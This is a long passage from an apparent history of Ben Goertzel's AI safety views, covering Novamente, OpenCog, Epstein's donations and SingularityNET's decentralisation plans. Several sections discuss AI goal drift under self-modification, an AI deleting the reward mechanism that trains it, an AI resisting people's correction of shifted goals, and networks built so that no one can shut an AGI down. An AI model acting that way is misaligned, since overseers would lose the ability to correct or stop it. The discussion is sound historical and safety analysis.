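The comparison with human cultures is suggestive at best, because shared biology may keep their general values in place, and Goertzel was asking about a machine without that biology. He admitted that the dual network was only a hypothesis. He called the chance of Friendliness failing under self-modification "extremely high", said Yudkowsky seemed to think it was fairly low, and noted that nobody had the mathematics to settle the question.

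Even an AI that reliably valued new and diverse patterns might have no use for people. The values that protected humans were the Hard ones, which were lower and more fragile. Goertzel hoped that these, taught by people and supported by the abstract values above them, would have "at least a prayer of survival".

The essay is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's March post, which explained how to make Friendliness dominate Novamente's other goals. In May he called a hierarchy with Friendliness at the top "intrinsically unworkable". It is unclear whether the company ever removed the MaximizeFriendliness node, or how the node was supposed to work alongside the PleasureNode.

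### Yudkowsky's replies

No direct reply from Yudkowsky to the March post is known, but he and Goertzel returned to the subject on SL4 in early May. Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather. People had made plausible arguments about the stability of weather systems, he said, until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He said intuitions about the stability of an AI's goals would probably be just as unreliable, and real study would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

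On 3 May Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because weather doesn't choose anything, while a Friendly AI would be a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve itself. He said that anyone who saw this as random drift was ignoring "the forces that make it more than random drift", and so could not build a Friendly AI.

In the toy example, this means that the AI removes its own errors. Goertzel thought its ability to find mistakes might get worse along with its judgement of what is Friendly. Yudkowsky thought a proper design would prevent this, but he also said that designers couldn't simply expect the necessary intelligence to be there, because it was part of what they had to create. His argument therefore describes a successful Friendly AI but gives no reason to think that Novamente would have been one.

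Yudkowsky (2002) answered Goertzel's essay three days later in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, arguing that Goertzel had confused two kinds of structure. Category structure concerns what is a kind of what, and traditionally has abstract concepts at the top. Event structure concerns what leads to what, which is how goals relate to subgoals, so the top goal doesn't have to be the most abstract concept.

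He pointed out that people's goals mostly involve moderately abstract categories, which psychologists call basic-level categories. These tend to be the most abstract categories that a person can still picture. People can picture a chair, for example, but not furniture in general. He thought people could easily think about much of Friendliness at this level, and that an AI might come to see the key concepts in the same way. He added that even very abstract goals could be stable if they were linked to concrete concepts and the AI kept getting feedback, perhaps from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

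This is a good objection to the claim that abstract values must end up at the top, and it also fits the March design, which used inheritance links (a category relation) to represent subgoals. It works less well against the drift argument. The yes/no button is another form of human correction, so on this point Yudkowsky's answer was close to Goertzel's remedy and depended just as heavily on the AI continuing to accept correction.

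Yudkowsky's worry about stability was almost the reverse of Goertzel's. In February 2002, he wrote that without extra machinery an AI's goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even when they were stupid or wrong, so he wanted the AI to treat its goals as uncertain.

In December Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a simple system of reward and punishment would "almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself. Such a mechanism works by changing the system's goals, he reasoned, so the current goals would favour deleting it. Novamente's teachers were supposed to instil the Hard values by much the same means, though Yudkowsky wasn't discussing Novamente. If he was right, the training would last only until the system could edit the mechanism that made it possible. Hibbard disagreed, arguing that a system able to simulate the future would refuse changes that harmed its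 values and so stay locked into serving human happiness. He also said that Goertzel had raised "exactly the opposite objection", that values might drift.

The two worries are compatible. An AI could reject every deliberate change to its goals while the meaning of those goals shifted through side effects it didn't recognise as changes. That would be worse than either problem alone, because the AI would then resist people trying to correct the shift.

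In a conversation quoted on SL4 in May 2004, Yudkowsky proposed starting with an "abstract invariant", a property that has to stay the same through every rewrite. The AI would then build only successors that it could prove would obey the invariant, "deductively (not probabilistically)". Proof matters because even a small chance of failure adds up over many rewrites. To use invented numbers, if each rewrite had a 99.9% chance of preserving Friendliness, 1,000 independent rewrites would have about a 37% chance of preserving it. This standard reflects Goertzel's point that small risks accumulate. But another participant immediately asked how anyone could prove that the invariant captured the right thing in every case, and a proof that an AI will keep its goal can't show that the goal was a good one.

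### From friendliness to "joyous growth"

Goertzel (2004) proposed a different goal in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. He suspected that no AI could improve itself radically and still hold on to Yudkowsky's principle, which by then centred on "humaneness", roughly the qualities that people wish they had. He thought a rule like "Don't kill humans" was too specific to last, and humaneness too messy. He preferred to maximise happiness, choice and growth. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe.

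He wrote that a principle of happiness and growth alone would be "definitively un-Friendly", because humans are far from maximally happy and their matter could be put to better use. Adding choice was meant to protect them, but choice was only one of three quantities to balance. When two beings wanted incompatible things, he would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth overall, an advantage a superintelligence could usually claim over a human.

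He proposed to build these principles into the whole of Novamente. The processes that created new concepts could get rewards for novelty and for concepts that tended to produce positive feelings. He thought the system already embodied choice because its many semi-autonomous software agents made decisions within limits set by the whole. But giving a program's parts some freedom doesn't give the program a reason to respect the freedom of others. Goertzel thought it "almost absurd" to try to make "be nice to humans" implicit in an architecture in this way.

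In two years, he had moved to goals that he expected to last longer but that protected people less. He was comfortable with this because a universe of joy, growth and choice mattered "a lot more" to him than whether the human race continued for millions of years. He did admit to a strong personal bias in favour of its survival.

### What did Novamente promise to do?

Neither the March post nor the May essay contains a pledge about the company's own conduct. Goertzel did not say what test result would make the company stop or whom it would consult. He suggested that the Novamente system might need continual human company to stay Friendly, but he never said that the firm would provide it or refuse to run the system without it. A keyword search of part of the SL4 archive found no such pledge elsewhere, though the unsearched part may contain one.

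Yudkowsky's design from the same period was more definite about who would wait and for what. It included a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers would ask the AI to delay a hard takeoff until their safety work caught up.

Goertzel's closest equivalent is the plan at the end of his 2004 essay. He recommended experimenting with AIs below human level, then presenting the findings to the public. If self-modifying AI looked too dangerous, people should proceed very slowly and build a stable AI guardian to stop anyone else from rushing ahead. If the danger looked acceptable, they should build AGI as fast as possible. He opposed letting one person or a "tiny research team" choose the guiding principle. But the plan was advice to humanity in general, and he didn't say how dangerous was too dangerous or give anyone outside Novamente the power to decide.

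In the same essay he did make one personal promise, that he "would never act against my own species". The promise is weaker than it sounds, because almost any AGI developer could make it sincerely, including one who was about to make a terrible mistake.

| Date | Statement | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Parameter settings can make Friendliness dominate Novamente's other goals | Design claim | Reworded by May; untested |
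| March 2002 | Contact with friendly people may keep the goal from drifting | Belief claim | No commitment to keep or break |
| May 2002 | The PleasureNode responds to the creation, diversity and preservation of patterns | Design claim | Reworded by 2004; its stability is untested |
| May 2002 | Training can give the system the Hard values | Design claim | Untested |
| May 2002 | Abstract values will probably outlast specific ones | Belief claim | No commitment to keep or break |
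| February 2004 | Novamente's architecture can embody happiness, growth and choice | Design claim | Untested |
| February 2004 | Humanity should experiment and consult before choosing how fast to proceed | Advice | Doesn't bind the firm |
| February 2004 | Goertzel will never act against his own species | Personal conduct pledge | Untested |

No Novamente system got far enough to test the design claims. It is unclear whether the company's code matched Goertzel's descriptions, because his is the only account of it.

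Goertzel did not oversell his approach. In May 2002 he wrote that it "provides no guarantee" that an AI 10,000 times smarter than humans would keep its original values, and that what would happen after repeated self-revision was "anybody's guess!" The last step of his 2004 plan was "Hope for the best!" Because he promised so little, Novamente had very few commitments it could break. Introducing a mathematical paper on goal drift in August 2008, he said that he "certainly didn't answer the question" (Goertzel, 2008). He was still working on it sixteen years later, when *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposed another approach.

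## Novamente: contract work, open code and a weaker promise

Novamente supported itself by selling ordinary software, but this never brought in enough money to fund AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Goertzel (2004) told the SL4 list in December that relying on the "minimal revenue" from narrow-AI consulting was "massively" too slow. He hoped to raise donations through the AGI Research Institute, the project's nonprofit side. By 2012 the firm had also tried virtual pets, open-source code and research grants. Goertzel's safety writing had also changed by then, from describing a friendly goal system to listing ways to improve the odds of a good outcome.

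### Defence contractors and a virtual dog

By September 2008, according to a profile of Goertzel, Novamente had more than 20 staff, headquarters in Silicon Valley and a development office near Washington. Its current and past clients included Northrop Grumman, which makes weapons and military aircraft, and CACI, a contractor to US defence and intelligence agencies. Its clients also included two public health bodies, the NIH Clinical Center and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the virtual-world company Electric Sheep. The profile doesn't describe the contracts, so it is unclear whether the defence firms bought anything connected with AGI.

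Goertzel made no known safety statement about the defence clients. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt discussed military AI only in general terms. While arguing that governments would never ban AI, they remarked that armed forces used it mostly for harmless-sounding work such as logistics.

There is no sign that Novamente promised not to sell to certain buyers or for certain uses. This is surprising because in 2010 Goertzel wrote that he was "a lot more worried about nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about hard takeoffs.

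The company's business also shifted. The Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography *Dr. Ben Goertzel* describes Novamente as a developer of question-answering software, while another biography of Goertzel, from about 2008, says it makes intelligent characters for online games and virtual worlds.

Virtual pets were part of the games work, but Goertzel also saw them as a step towards AGI. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference hosted by the Singularity Institute, he showed two female avatars, both controlled by Brazilian programmers, playing with a dog in Second Life. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) found his material on language surprisingly basic for a talk with such a grand title. Goertzel ended the talk by asking for money and C++ programmers.

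Goertzel and Pitt later explained how a game character was supposed to learn right from wrong:

1. Programmers give it some basic demands, taken from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation. For example, a demand for certainty makes it explore, and a demand for affiliation makes it seek company.
2. Human players act as its teachers. They reward or reproach it and explain why.
3. It also watches how the players treat each other.
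4. After many such episodes, it works out what they have in common and applies that to new situations.

This was a more practical version of the 2002 plan to train Novamente to value life and happiness. That plan needed a system that could see and hear people, whereas software in a virtual world can presumably read the other characters' actions directly.

But in 2012 the player-teachers were still only planned, and Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that they hadn't chosen the current demands to promote friendliness, but mainly to see how the demands interacted. So ten years after Goertzel described the MaximizeFriendliness node, the system his team was running apparently had no such goal.

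### OpenCog and the Singularity Institute

In 2008 Novamente and the Singularity Institute launched OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on code from Novamente. It was built around the AtomSpace, a shared store of knowledge, and a server that scheduled the learning and reasoning programs that used it. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, a web page from late 2008 or early 2009, credits the Institute with contributing much of the money and Novamente with contributing much of the staff. In January 2008 the Institute funded a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time developer, Joel Pitt, who later co-wrote the "Nine Ways" paper. Google paid for eleven students to write code that summer, and 30 people came to a developers' meeting in October.

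The same page contains a rare safety promise made by an organisation rather than by Goertzel personally. It included "tools and protocols for AGI safety" in the project's long-term aim of bringing beneficial AGI closer. The page did not describe any of the listed software components as a safety tool, and the task had no named person or date attached. It is unclear whether anyone ever built such a tool.

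Novamente's 2008 profile still advertised a "proprietary" Novamente Cognition Engine, so the firm's commitment to open code covered only part of its work.

Goertzel's title at the Institute, Director of Research, overstated his role. According to the Lifeboat biography, he was responsible for the direction of the whole research division, but in 2010 he wrote that he had never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. He thought this was normal for a small organisation, but it makes the title poor evidence that either body was supervising the other's safety work.

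Goertzel gave up the title after Vassar replaced Emerson as leader and the Institute turned away from OpenCog. He described no quarrel over safety, but by 2012 he and Pitt were saying that they differed with the Institute on principle, because it now preferred closed development. In 2007 Goertzel had said that the Institute paid more attention than Novamente to broader ethical questions, and nobody else is known to have taken over that work.

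The partnership looks stranger because Yudkowsky had said in 2005 that Novamente would kill everyone if it succeeded. Three years later, the Institute he had co-founded was paying people to work on software that came from Novamente. In 2010 he remarked that he and Goertzel each thought the other "mostly harmless".

The two remarks are consistent if Yudkowsky expected Novamente to fail, since it would be deadly only if it worked. That might also explain why the Institute was willing to fund OpenCog, but the Institute's reasons are unknown, and Emerson may have disagreed with Yudkowsky. Either way, "mostly harmless" was not an endorsement of Goertzel's safety plans.

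### Research grants and Jeffrey Epstein's donations

The financial crisis of 2008 hurt Goertzel's small companies, and he closed one that used AI to predict market sentiment. Some of his research money came from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel reconstructed what he had received, using Epstein's emails released by the US Department of Justice. Epstein first gave about $100,000 in 2001 for a research fellowship at the University of New Mexico. In 2009 he gave about $50,000 for work on a book about AGI, $10,000 for a conference, and $2,000 to the Singularity Institute for a videographer.

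Later donations helped Goertzel win much larger sums. Mycroft, in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million*, an investigation for the South China Morning Post, found that Epstein provided at least US$113,000 for OpenCog between 2010 and 2015. Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026) describes the arrangement. A Hong Kong government fund required an industry sponsor to pay 10% of each project's costs. Epstein gave the money to Humanity+, a nonprofit that Goertzel chaired in 2010. Humanity+ then passed it to Novamente, which acted as the sponsor. Three university projects received HK$8.9 million, or about US$1.14 million. In 2011 Goertzel told Epstein that he couldn't afford to put in $10,000 himself.

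Goertzel puts Epstein's total at about $360,000 and writes that about $100,000 of it came after Epstein was sentenced in 2008. His itemised list has the same total but shows $100,000 before the sentencing and about $260,000 after it.

Mycroft reported no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes. Goertzel regrets taking the money and accepts that he should have looked into Epstein's background. He says Epstein never tried to control the research. There is no sign that the donations changed Goertzel's safety promises, but Novamente had no known rule about whose money it would refuse.

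### The "Scary Idea" and a possible pause

Goertzel wrote his October 2010 essay after readers of an earlier post told him they hoped OpenCog would fail. One compared building an AGI without being completely sure of its safety to committing the Holocaust. In the essay, which IEET republished, he pieced together the reasoning behind the Institute's "Scary Idea", its view that AGI without a safety proof would probably be fatal:

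1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift away from them quickly.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI was provably Friendly to begin with, the takeoff would very probably produce something that didn't respect people's right to exist.

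Goertzel thought the argument made sense if the premises were true. He found the first plausible but had much more trouble with the others. He wrote that human values had changed over time, already took many forms and seemed "fairly robust". He had no strong sense of the odds in the fourth premise.

The third premise matters most for his plan. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. If he was right, researchers can safely learn a lot from simpler systems first, but if a takeoff can start earlier, those experiments are dangerous. He offered only his own expectation on this point, though he complained that the Institute had no careful argument for its view.

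Goertzel also thought that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discouraged "squashing other sentiences". He wasn't sure of this, but he expressed a similar idea in his January 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, where he called turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse a "stupid" goal, somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standards of someone with different goals. Their working definitions of intelligence, as both recognised, separated an agent's goals from its ability to achieve them, so on those definitions greater intelligence alone gives no protection.

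Goertzel had better arguments against requiring a proof. Any proof about a physical computer depends on the current laws of physics, which scientists may revise. Nobody knew how to define safety as a mathematically precise goal. He also suspected that any practical AGI, with limited computing power, would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. The objection about physics is fairly weak, since a proof that assumes known physics could still rule out many failures. The difficulty of defining safety is much more serious, and it applies to Goertzel's approach as well.

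His alternative was to study early systems first, which was supposed to yield a theory of AGI ethics. Humanity would then "collectively" decide what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing AGI development, or creating an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and prevent dangerous technologies from going wrong.

This was the closest Goertzel came to offering a pause, but he didn't say which results would justify one, who would speak for humanity, or whether Novamente would obey. In the same essay, he wrote that the human race was "not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, the economist Robin Hanson agreed with him that a provably friendly design was a remote hope. But Goertzel's last step depends on coordination against unfriendly AI, and Hanson saw little point in trying that any time soon and thought that attempting a world government for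 the purpose would be riskier.

Goertzel and Pitt made a collective pause look even less likely in 2012. They considered a government ban on AGI before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AGI is close. Before such a moment, they argued, governments wouldn't give up the economic benefits of AI and couldn't draw a clear line between narrow AI and early AGI. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on tests for measuring progress. After such a moment, some countries would continue development while others negotiated, and secret AGI work would be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. A collective pause would face the same problems as a ban.

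### The case for open code

Goertzel and Pitt intuitively preferred open development but didn't try to prove that it was safer. They distrusted elite groups that claimed to know what was best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". A closed group could also lose control of its AGI, for instance if an outsider seized it or a member defected. If the code were public, outside theorists could find specific flaws and more people would look for bugs.

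One objection to open code is that terrorists could copy it and build something dangerous. Goertzel and Pitt answered that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public, and terrorists seldom had the engineering skills to use it. They admitted that nobody understood this pattern well enough to quantify the risk. Their answer also gets weaker as the software improves, because a capable AGI might supply the skills its users lack.

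Open code is an outside check, since anyone can inspect the work and object to it. In that respect it went further than the 2007 arrangement with the Institute. Its value depends on how many competent people look, and OpenCog was a small project. Outsiders also couldn't stop the work, and publication makes stopping harder for everyone. If humanity had chosen to pause, Goertzel could have paused his own team but not recalled the copies other people already had.

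### Nine ways to improve the odds

The first two of the nine ways concern moral education. Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to have the full range of human ethical abilities, which they matched to six kinds of memory. Memory of past events, for example, would let it judge a situation by comparing it with earlier ones, and memory of procedures would let it do the right thing out of habit. People would teach it in stages, so that it learned to share before anyone explained justice to it. The teachers would have to let the AGI see them following their own principles. Bugaj and Goertzel's *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* had already suggested that an AGI should encounter its ethical principles in its own experience.

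The third way was a stable hierarchy of goals. Designers would choose one or more top goals, the system would derive subgoals from them, and these goals would govern a "significant percentage" of its activity. The rest could be spontaneous, with a check for predicted harm to the system's goals. In 2002 Goertzel had worried that a goal's meaning would shift as the system rewrote the concepts around it. Now he and Pitt argued that these concepts would make the goal harder to remove. If both are right, the system could keep a goal permanently while its meaning changed.

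They also wanted early self-improvement to be fairly slow and to involve people closely. This would require an AGI with a strong built-in desire to consult others before changing itself. They did not suggest a speed limit or a trigger for stopping, although Yudkowsky's crude improvement counter of 2001 had included both.

Two more ways concerned whose values the AGI should have. Goertzel and Pitt proposed linking the AGI closely to the "Global Brain", a name for people, computers and the Internet viewed as one thinking system. Many people could then train the AGI at once, and online tools could collect their values to use in its top goals. As a precedent for online consultation, they cited the New Zealand police, who let the public help draft a policing law on a wiki in 2007.

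But people online mostly talk to others who agree with them. So Goertzel and Pitt also wanted opponents to explore possible futures together in detail, a method that had helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully. They hoped for a "blend" of views that everyone agreed kept enough of their own position. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition would instead have software work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt trusted human discussion more and thought the tools for it would be easier to build, but they still needed those tools to be ready before the first powerful AGI.

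The seventh way was a community of AGIs that could correct any member that went wrong. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that it would give no protection if one member rapidly became far more capable than the others. AGIs running similar software might also share the same mistake. The eighth was to develop ethical theory alongside the software, possibly with an AGI Nanny enforcing a slower pace. Goertzel and Pitt didn't know how a Nanny could come to power ethically, and they recognized that a team building one might have to race a less patient team that was using a copy of the same code.

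Finally, they wanted to develop AGI sooner. They argued that the same AGI ideas would take longer to implement in 2012 than ten years later, when computers and programming tools would be better, so starting early would give ethical theory more time to keep up. Yudkowsky had used a similar argument in 2001, before he decided to wait. It assumes that early work doesn't help anyone rush later, which is hard to believe if the early work is open source. The argument also suited a company looking for AGI funding, though that doesn't make it wrong.

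In the table below, "kept" means only that Goertzel still recommended the idea, since no AGI existed to test any of the nine on.

| Way (2012) | Goertzel's earlier position | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Build in a full range of ethical abilities | The system must learn to recognise human happiness (2002) | Reworded and broadened |
| Teach ethics in stages | Train the system to value life and happiness (2002) | Kept |
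| Create a stable goal hierarchy | Make Friendliness dominate (March 2002); a hierarchy with it at the top is unworkable (May 2002) | Reworded; the hierarchy returned, but the current demands weren't chosen for Friendliness |
| Keep early self-improvement slow and involve people | Keep Novamente in the company of friendly humans (2002) | Kept |
| Link AGI to the Global Brain | No close equivalent as a safety measure | New |
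| Build consensus about values | A tiny team shouldn't choose the guiding principle (2004) | Kept, with a method added |
| Create a community of AGIs | AIs may prefer each other's company and grow indifferent to people (2001) | New, and hard to reconcile with the old worry |
| Advance ethics and software together | Experiment first, and build an AI guardian if the danger looks too great (2004) | Kept |
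| Develop AGI sooner | Build it as fast as possible if the danger looks acceptable (2004) | Reworded; the condition is gone |

Goertzel's firm most clearly did what it said it would when it published OpenCog's code, although it kept its own engine proprietary. It is not known what came of the aim of building safety tools.

### Money or a change of mind?

Shortage of money explains a lot about Novamente's business. Open code brought in volunteers, students and engineers paid by other organisations, and the Hong Kong grants funded work that consulting couldn't. Lack of money explains much less about the safety promises, because most of Ben Goertzel's doubts in 2010 were old. In March 2002, he had written that there was "no guarantee" that Friendliness would survive repeated self-modification. Two months later, he called a hard takeoff plausible but said there was no way to estimate how fast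 the AI's intelligence would grow. He had expected gradual progress even earlier. In October 2000, Yudkowsky described him in *`friendly AI' research* as imagining an AI that grew smarter slowly and still worked within a human economy.

Some of Goertzel's beliefs changed. In 2002 he called the chance of Friendliness failing under self-modification "extremely high", but by 2010 he had no strong sense of the odds. In 2001 he feared that AIs would grow indifferent to people, but by 2010 he thought intelligence might make them care. Both changes made it easier to justify building AGI, though no existing system could have provided evidence for them. He needed donors and was answering people who compared his work to mass murder. Both gave him a reason to sound hopeful, but it isn't possible to tell how much either influenced him.

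Goertzel's 2004 goal of happiness, growth and choice covered the whole universe and gave humans no special place. The 2012 paper instead defines a Friendly AI as one that promotes human joy and growth and respects human choice. Goertzel and Pitt no longer expected anyone to guarantee Friendliness, but Friendliness as they defined it would protect people better than the 2004 goal.

Goertzel was short of money throughout, and in 2001 he struggled to pay his rent, so poverty can't easily explain why his views changed. It may help explain why he never named a result that would make Novamente stop, since that pledge would have been expensive for a company living from contract to contract. His sincere belief that advanced AGI would cure diseases also gave him a reason to avoid the pledge. In 2010 he joked that anyone who held AGI back over speculative fears was killing his grandmother.

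## SingularityNET: decentralised control as the safety promise

In 2017 Goertzel helped to start SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI programs with its own digital currency. He was then chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company behind the humanoid robot Sophia, and its founder, David Hanson, joined him in the venture. SingularityNET gave Goertzel a way to fund AGI research without consulting contracts. His main safety argument had been that a goal inside Novamente's software would make it safe, but he now argued that SingularityNET's AGI would be safer because nobody would own it.

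Ben Goertzel had the idea of decentralised control before SingularityNET existed. In a 2026 debate that Liron Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he recalled that as soon as the web appeared, he wanted an AI whose parts ran on machines all over the world "with no central owner or controller".

### Tokens and Hyperon

SingularityNET's currency consists of tokens, which are tradable units recorded on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers. SingularityNET launched its first token, AGI, in 2017 and reserved a stock of tokens to pay developers whose code ran on the platform. According to Techopedia, people could use a later version, AGIX, to buy AI services and vote on governance proposals.

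The same token was therefore used for payment, investment and voting. Anyone could presumably gain influence by buying more tokens, and holders who hoped the price would rise had a reason to want AGI soon.

The AGI itself was to come from Hyperon, a rebuilt version of OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a design that learns both on its own and through "human education and supervision", and predicts that systems centred on large language models won't reach human-level AGI. Hyperon adds logical reasoning and a process that breeds and tests small programs. In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that three years' work had produced an infrastructure that "basically works", and that his team was now moving two decades of AGI prototypes onto it.

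### How divided control is supposed to help

Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, gave a short version of the safety argument in 2025, in reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Together with his later writing, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI will serve whoever controls it. A company wants profit and a government wants power, so the welfare of people in general comes second for both.
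2. If the AGI runs on many people's machines and has no central owner, no single owner can turn it to private ends.
3. Thousands or millions of people will help to build and govern it, so it is less likely to end up with narrow, destructive goals.
4. Its code and reasoning will be public, so outsiders can notice when something is going wrong.

He also told DL News that this would make AGI "a global commons like the internet or Linux" and weaken the case for a race between countries.

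The first two steps are about human misuse, and they are fairly persuasive if the network has no hidden owner. The third is about the AGI's own goals, and it needs a mechanism for turning many participants' wishes into a program's goals. Goertzel compared decentralised AGI to open-source software, which is often safer than closed software. But the participants may not agree on what counts as a bad value the way programmers mostly agree on what counts as a bug.

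Goertzel made a more careful version of the argument in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026). He wrote that decentralisation isn't automatically safe, and that its safety depends on seven conditions, which he called "hinges".

| Hinge | The question | What Goertzel expects from his design |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant computers that governments can watch? | No, Hyperon will run on ordinary, scattered machines |
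| Observability | Can people tell what the system is doing? | Yes, they can read its logical reasoning and search its memory |
| Takeoff | Is self-improvement gradual or sudden? | Unknown, but people will be able to follow the changes |
| Forkability | Can someone run a copy alone, for their own purposes? | Yes, but the copy loses what made the network powerful |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of a breakaway group? | Yes, because every participant helps to improve it |
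| Offence and defence | Does an early lead help attackers or defenders more? | Many watchers help defenders, but no design makes engineered diseases easy to handle |
| Stewardship | Do the people in charge mean well, and are they competent? | The network will blend its participants' aims, within constitutional limits |

Hardly any of this can be tested yet, but the current software from Goertzel's team gives some hints. In the Shapira debate he described OmegaCLAW, an agent that can rewrite its own code while someone chats with it. People can read its symbolic memory, but it relies on ordinary language models for much of its ability, and Goertzel calls their design "pretty much a black box". An important part of its thinking is therefore as hidden as in any company's AI. It is also easy to copy, because the code was already public and he planned to release a version that people could run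 on their own machines. That is reasonable for a prototype he considers too weak to be dangerous, but protection against breakaway copies will have to be added before the software becomes capable.

### Who votes, and who could stop a release

On 24 October 2023 SingularityNET's community elected a Supervisory Council. Blockchain News reports that the council's task was to draft a framework to ensure that no central power could control SingularityNET's AGI systems. The result was the *Decentralization Blueprint*. Its main authors were two council members, a member of the council's task force and someone from the SingularityNET Foundation, which ran the project.

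The document is unusually frank for one that an organisation published about itself. The council had a seven-month term and could only make proposals. Its members realised at their first meeting that they had "no idea why the voters had voted for us", and they finished without any procedure for handing over their work. They found it fairly easy to share decisions about discretionary grants, but found that community involvement in major strategy was "not always welcome". After publicly opposing the Foundation's position in a major vote, they wondered how this would affect their chances of future positions. The vote may have been the one on the 2024 token merger, since the organisations announced that plan during the council's term.

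The council also rejected a central part of the safety argument. It did not think open code or a decentralised blockchain could substitute for including the people AGI would affect, "that is, all of humanity". It complained that nobody was asking what "beneficial" meant, or for whom. It wrote that more and more money was going to development and infrastructure, and "almost nothing towards ethics and safety".

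The council was a weak outside check, because there is no sign that it could block anything. Before a launch, the Foundation could stop a release by not publishing its work. Token holders could vote on proposals, but it is unclear whether a vote against a release would have bound the Foundation.

After a launch on a fully decentralised network, the Foundation would also lose the power to stop the AGI. Enough of the people running the machines would have to agree to switch them off, and anyone who disagreed could keep a copy running. OpenCog was already hard to recall because its code was open, and a network designed to have no off switch would be even harder to recall. The power to stop the AGI would therefore be most concentrated while the system was unfinished and would nearly disappear once it was running.

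SingularityNET made one pledge about its own conduct that outsiders can check. Its white paper provided for the community to take over the wallets holding its funds, and the Foundation was supposed to give up its other powers gradually. In 2024 the Blueprint listed the wallets among the things still to be handed over, so SingularityNET had not fulfilled the pledge, but it had not dropped it either.

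### The alliance of 2024

In March 2024 SingularityNET proposed merging its token, AGIX, with those of Fetch.ai, which develops software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which works on data sharing. ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* reported that Fetch.ai's token, FET, would be renamed ASI, for artificial superintelligence. Someone with 1,000 AGIX would receive about 433 ASI. At prices on 26 March, the maximum supply of ASI would be worth $7.6 billion. The plan needed majority approval from each project's community, and the FET and AGIX communities voted to go ahead.

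Goertzel, Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai, and Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy of Ocean were to lead the alliance. tastycrypto's *Superintelligence Alliance* names Sheikh as chairman and Goertzel as chief executive. The three foundations stayed legally independent, and each could apply the alliance's values "as it sees fit". So although the members shared a currency, they apparently had no safety rule that one could enforce against another.

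The partnership lasted about a year and a half. In October 2025, Ocean withdrew its directors and resigned "effective immediately", according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Ocean said it needed independent control over its token's economics. Forkast reported that Ocean also blamed pressure from Fetch.ai, and that the members had struggled to combine very different technical approaches.

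On 4 November Fetch.ai's company and three token holders sued Ocean and its founders in a New York federal court. The dispute, described in CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures*, concerns roughly 700 million tokens that Ocean had set aside for its community. Ocean had called the body in charge of them "fully decentralized and autonomous". The plaintiffs allege that a small group moved the tokens to a Cayman Islands company, converted 661 million of them into 286 million FET, and sold about 263 million FET. Ocean's lawyer called it "a very strange lawsuit". Goertzel said that some of Ocean's actions had unpleasantly surprised him and that he would leave the legal questions to lawyers.

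In February 2026 the founders argued that the New York court had no jurisdiction over them, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*. No ruling on the allegations is known, and SingularityNET is not a defendant. But the case depends on whether a few people controlled an organisation that called itself decentralised, and the same question could be asked about any network whose safety depends on having no owner. The evidence in this case would be financial records, whereas people might not find out that someone controlled an AGI until that person had used it.

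Fetch.ai and SingularityNET remain, along with CUDOS, a computing company that joined later in 2024. Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* gives late 2026 or early 2027 as the expected date for the full opening of the alliance's own blockchain, ASI:Chain. In mid-2026 only a test version for developers existed, and the alliance was inviting volunteers to run validators, the computers that check and record a blockchain's transactions. Shapira's 2026 debate put the token's market value at $541 million, and Goertzel joked that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI". The $541 million is a different measure from the $7.6 billion of 2024, since a market value normally leaves out tokens that aren't yet in circulation.

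The delay matters because the Blueprint's goal was to fully decentralise control "in time for the emergence of AGI". In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the Goertzel-led AGI Society, pointed out that Huang hadn't specified a definition or test. But if he is right, a company owns the first AGI, and decentralised control wasn't ready in time.

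### Three dangers, and one that decentralisation suits

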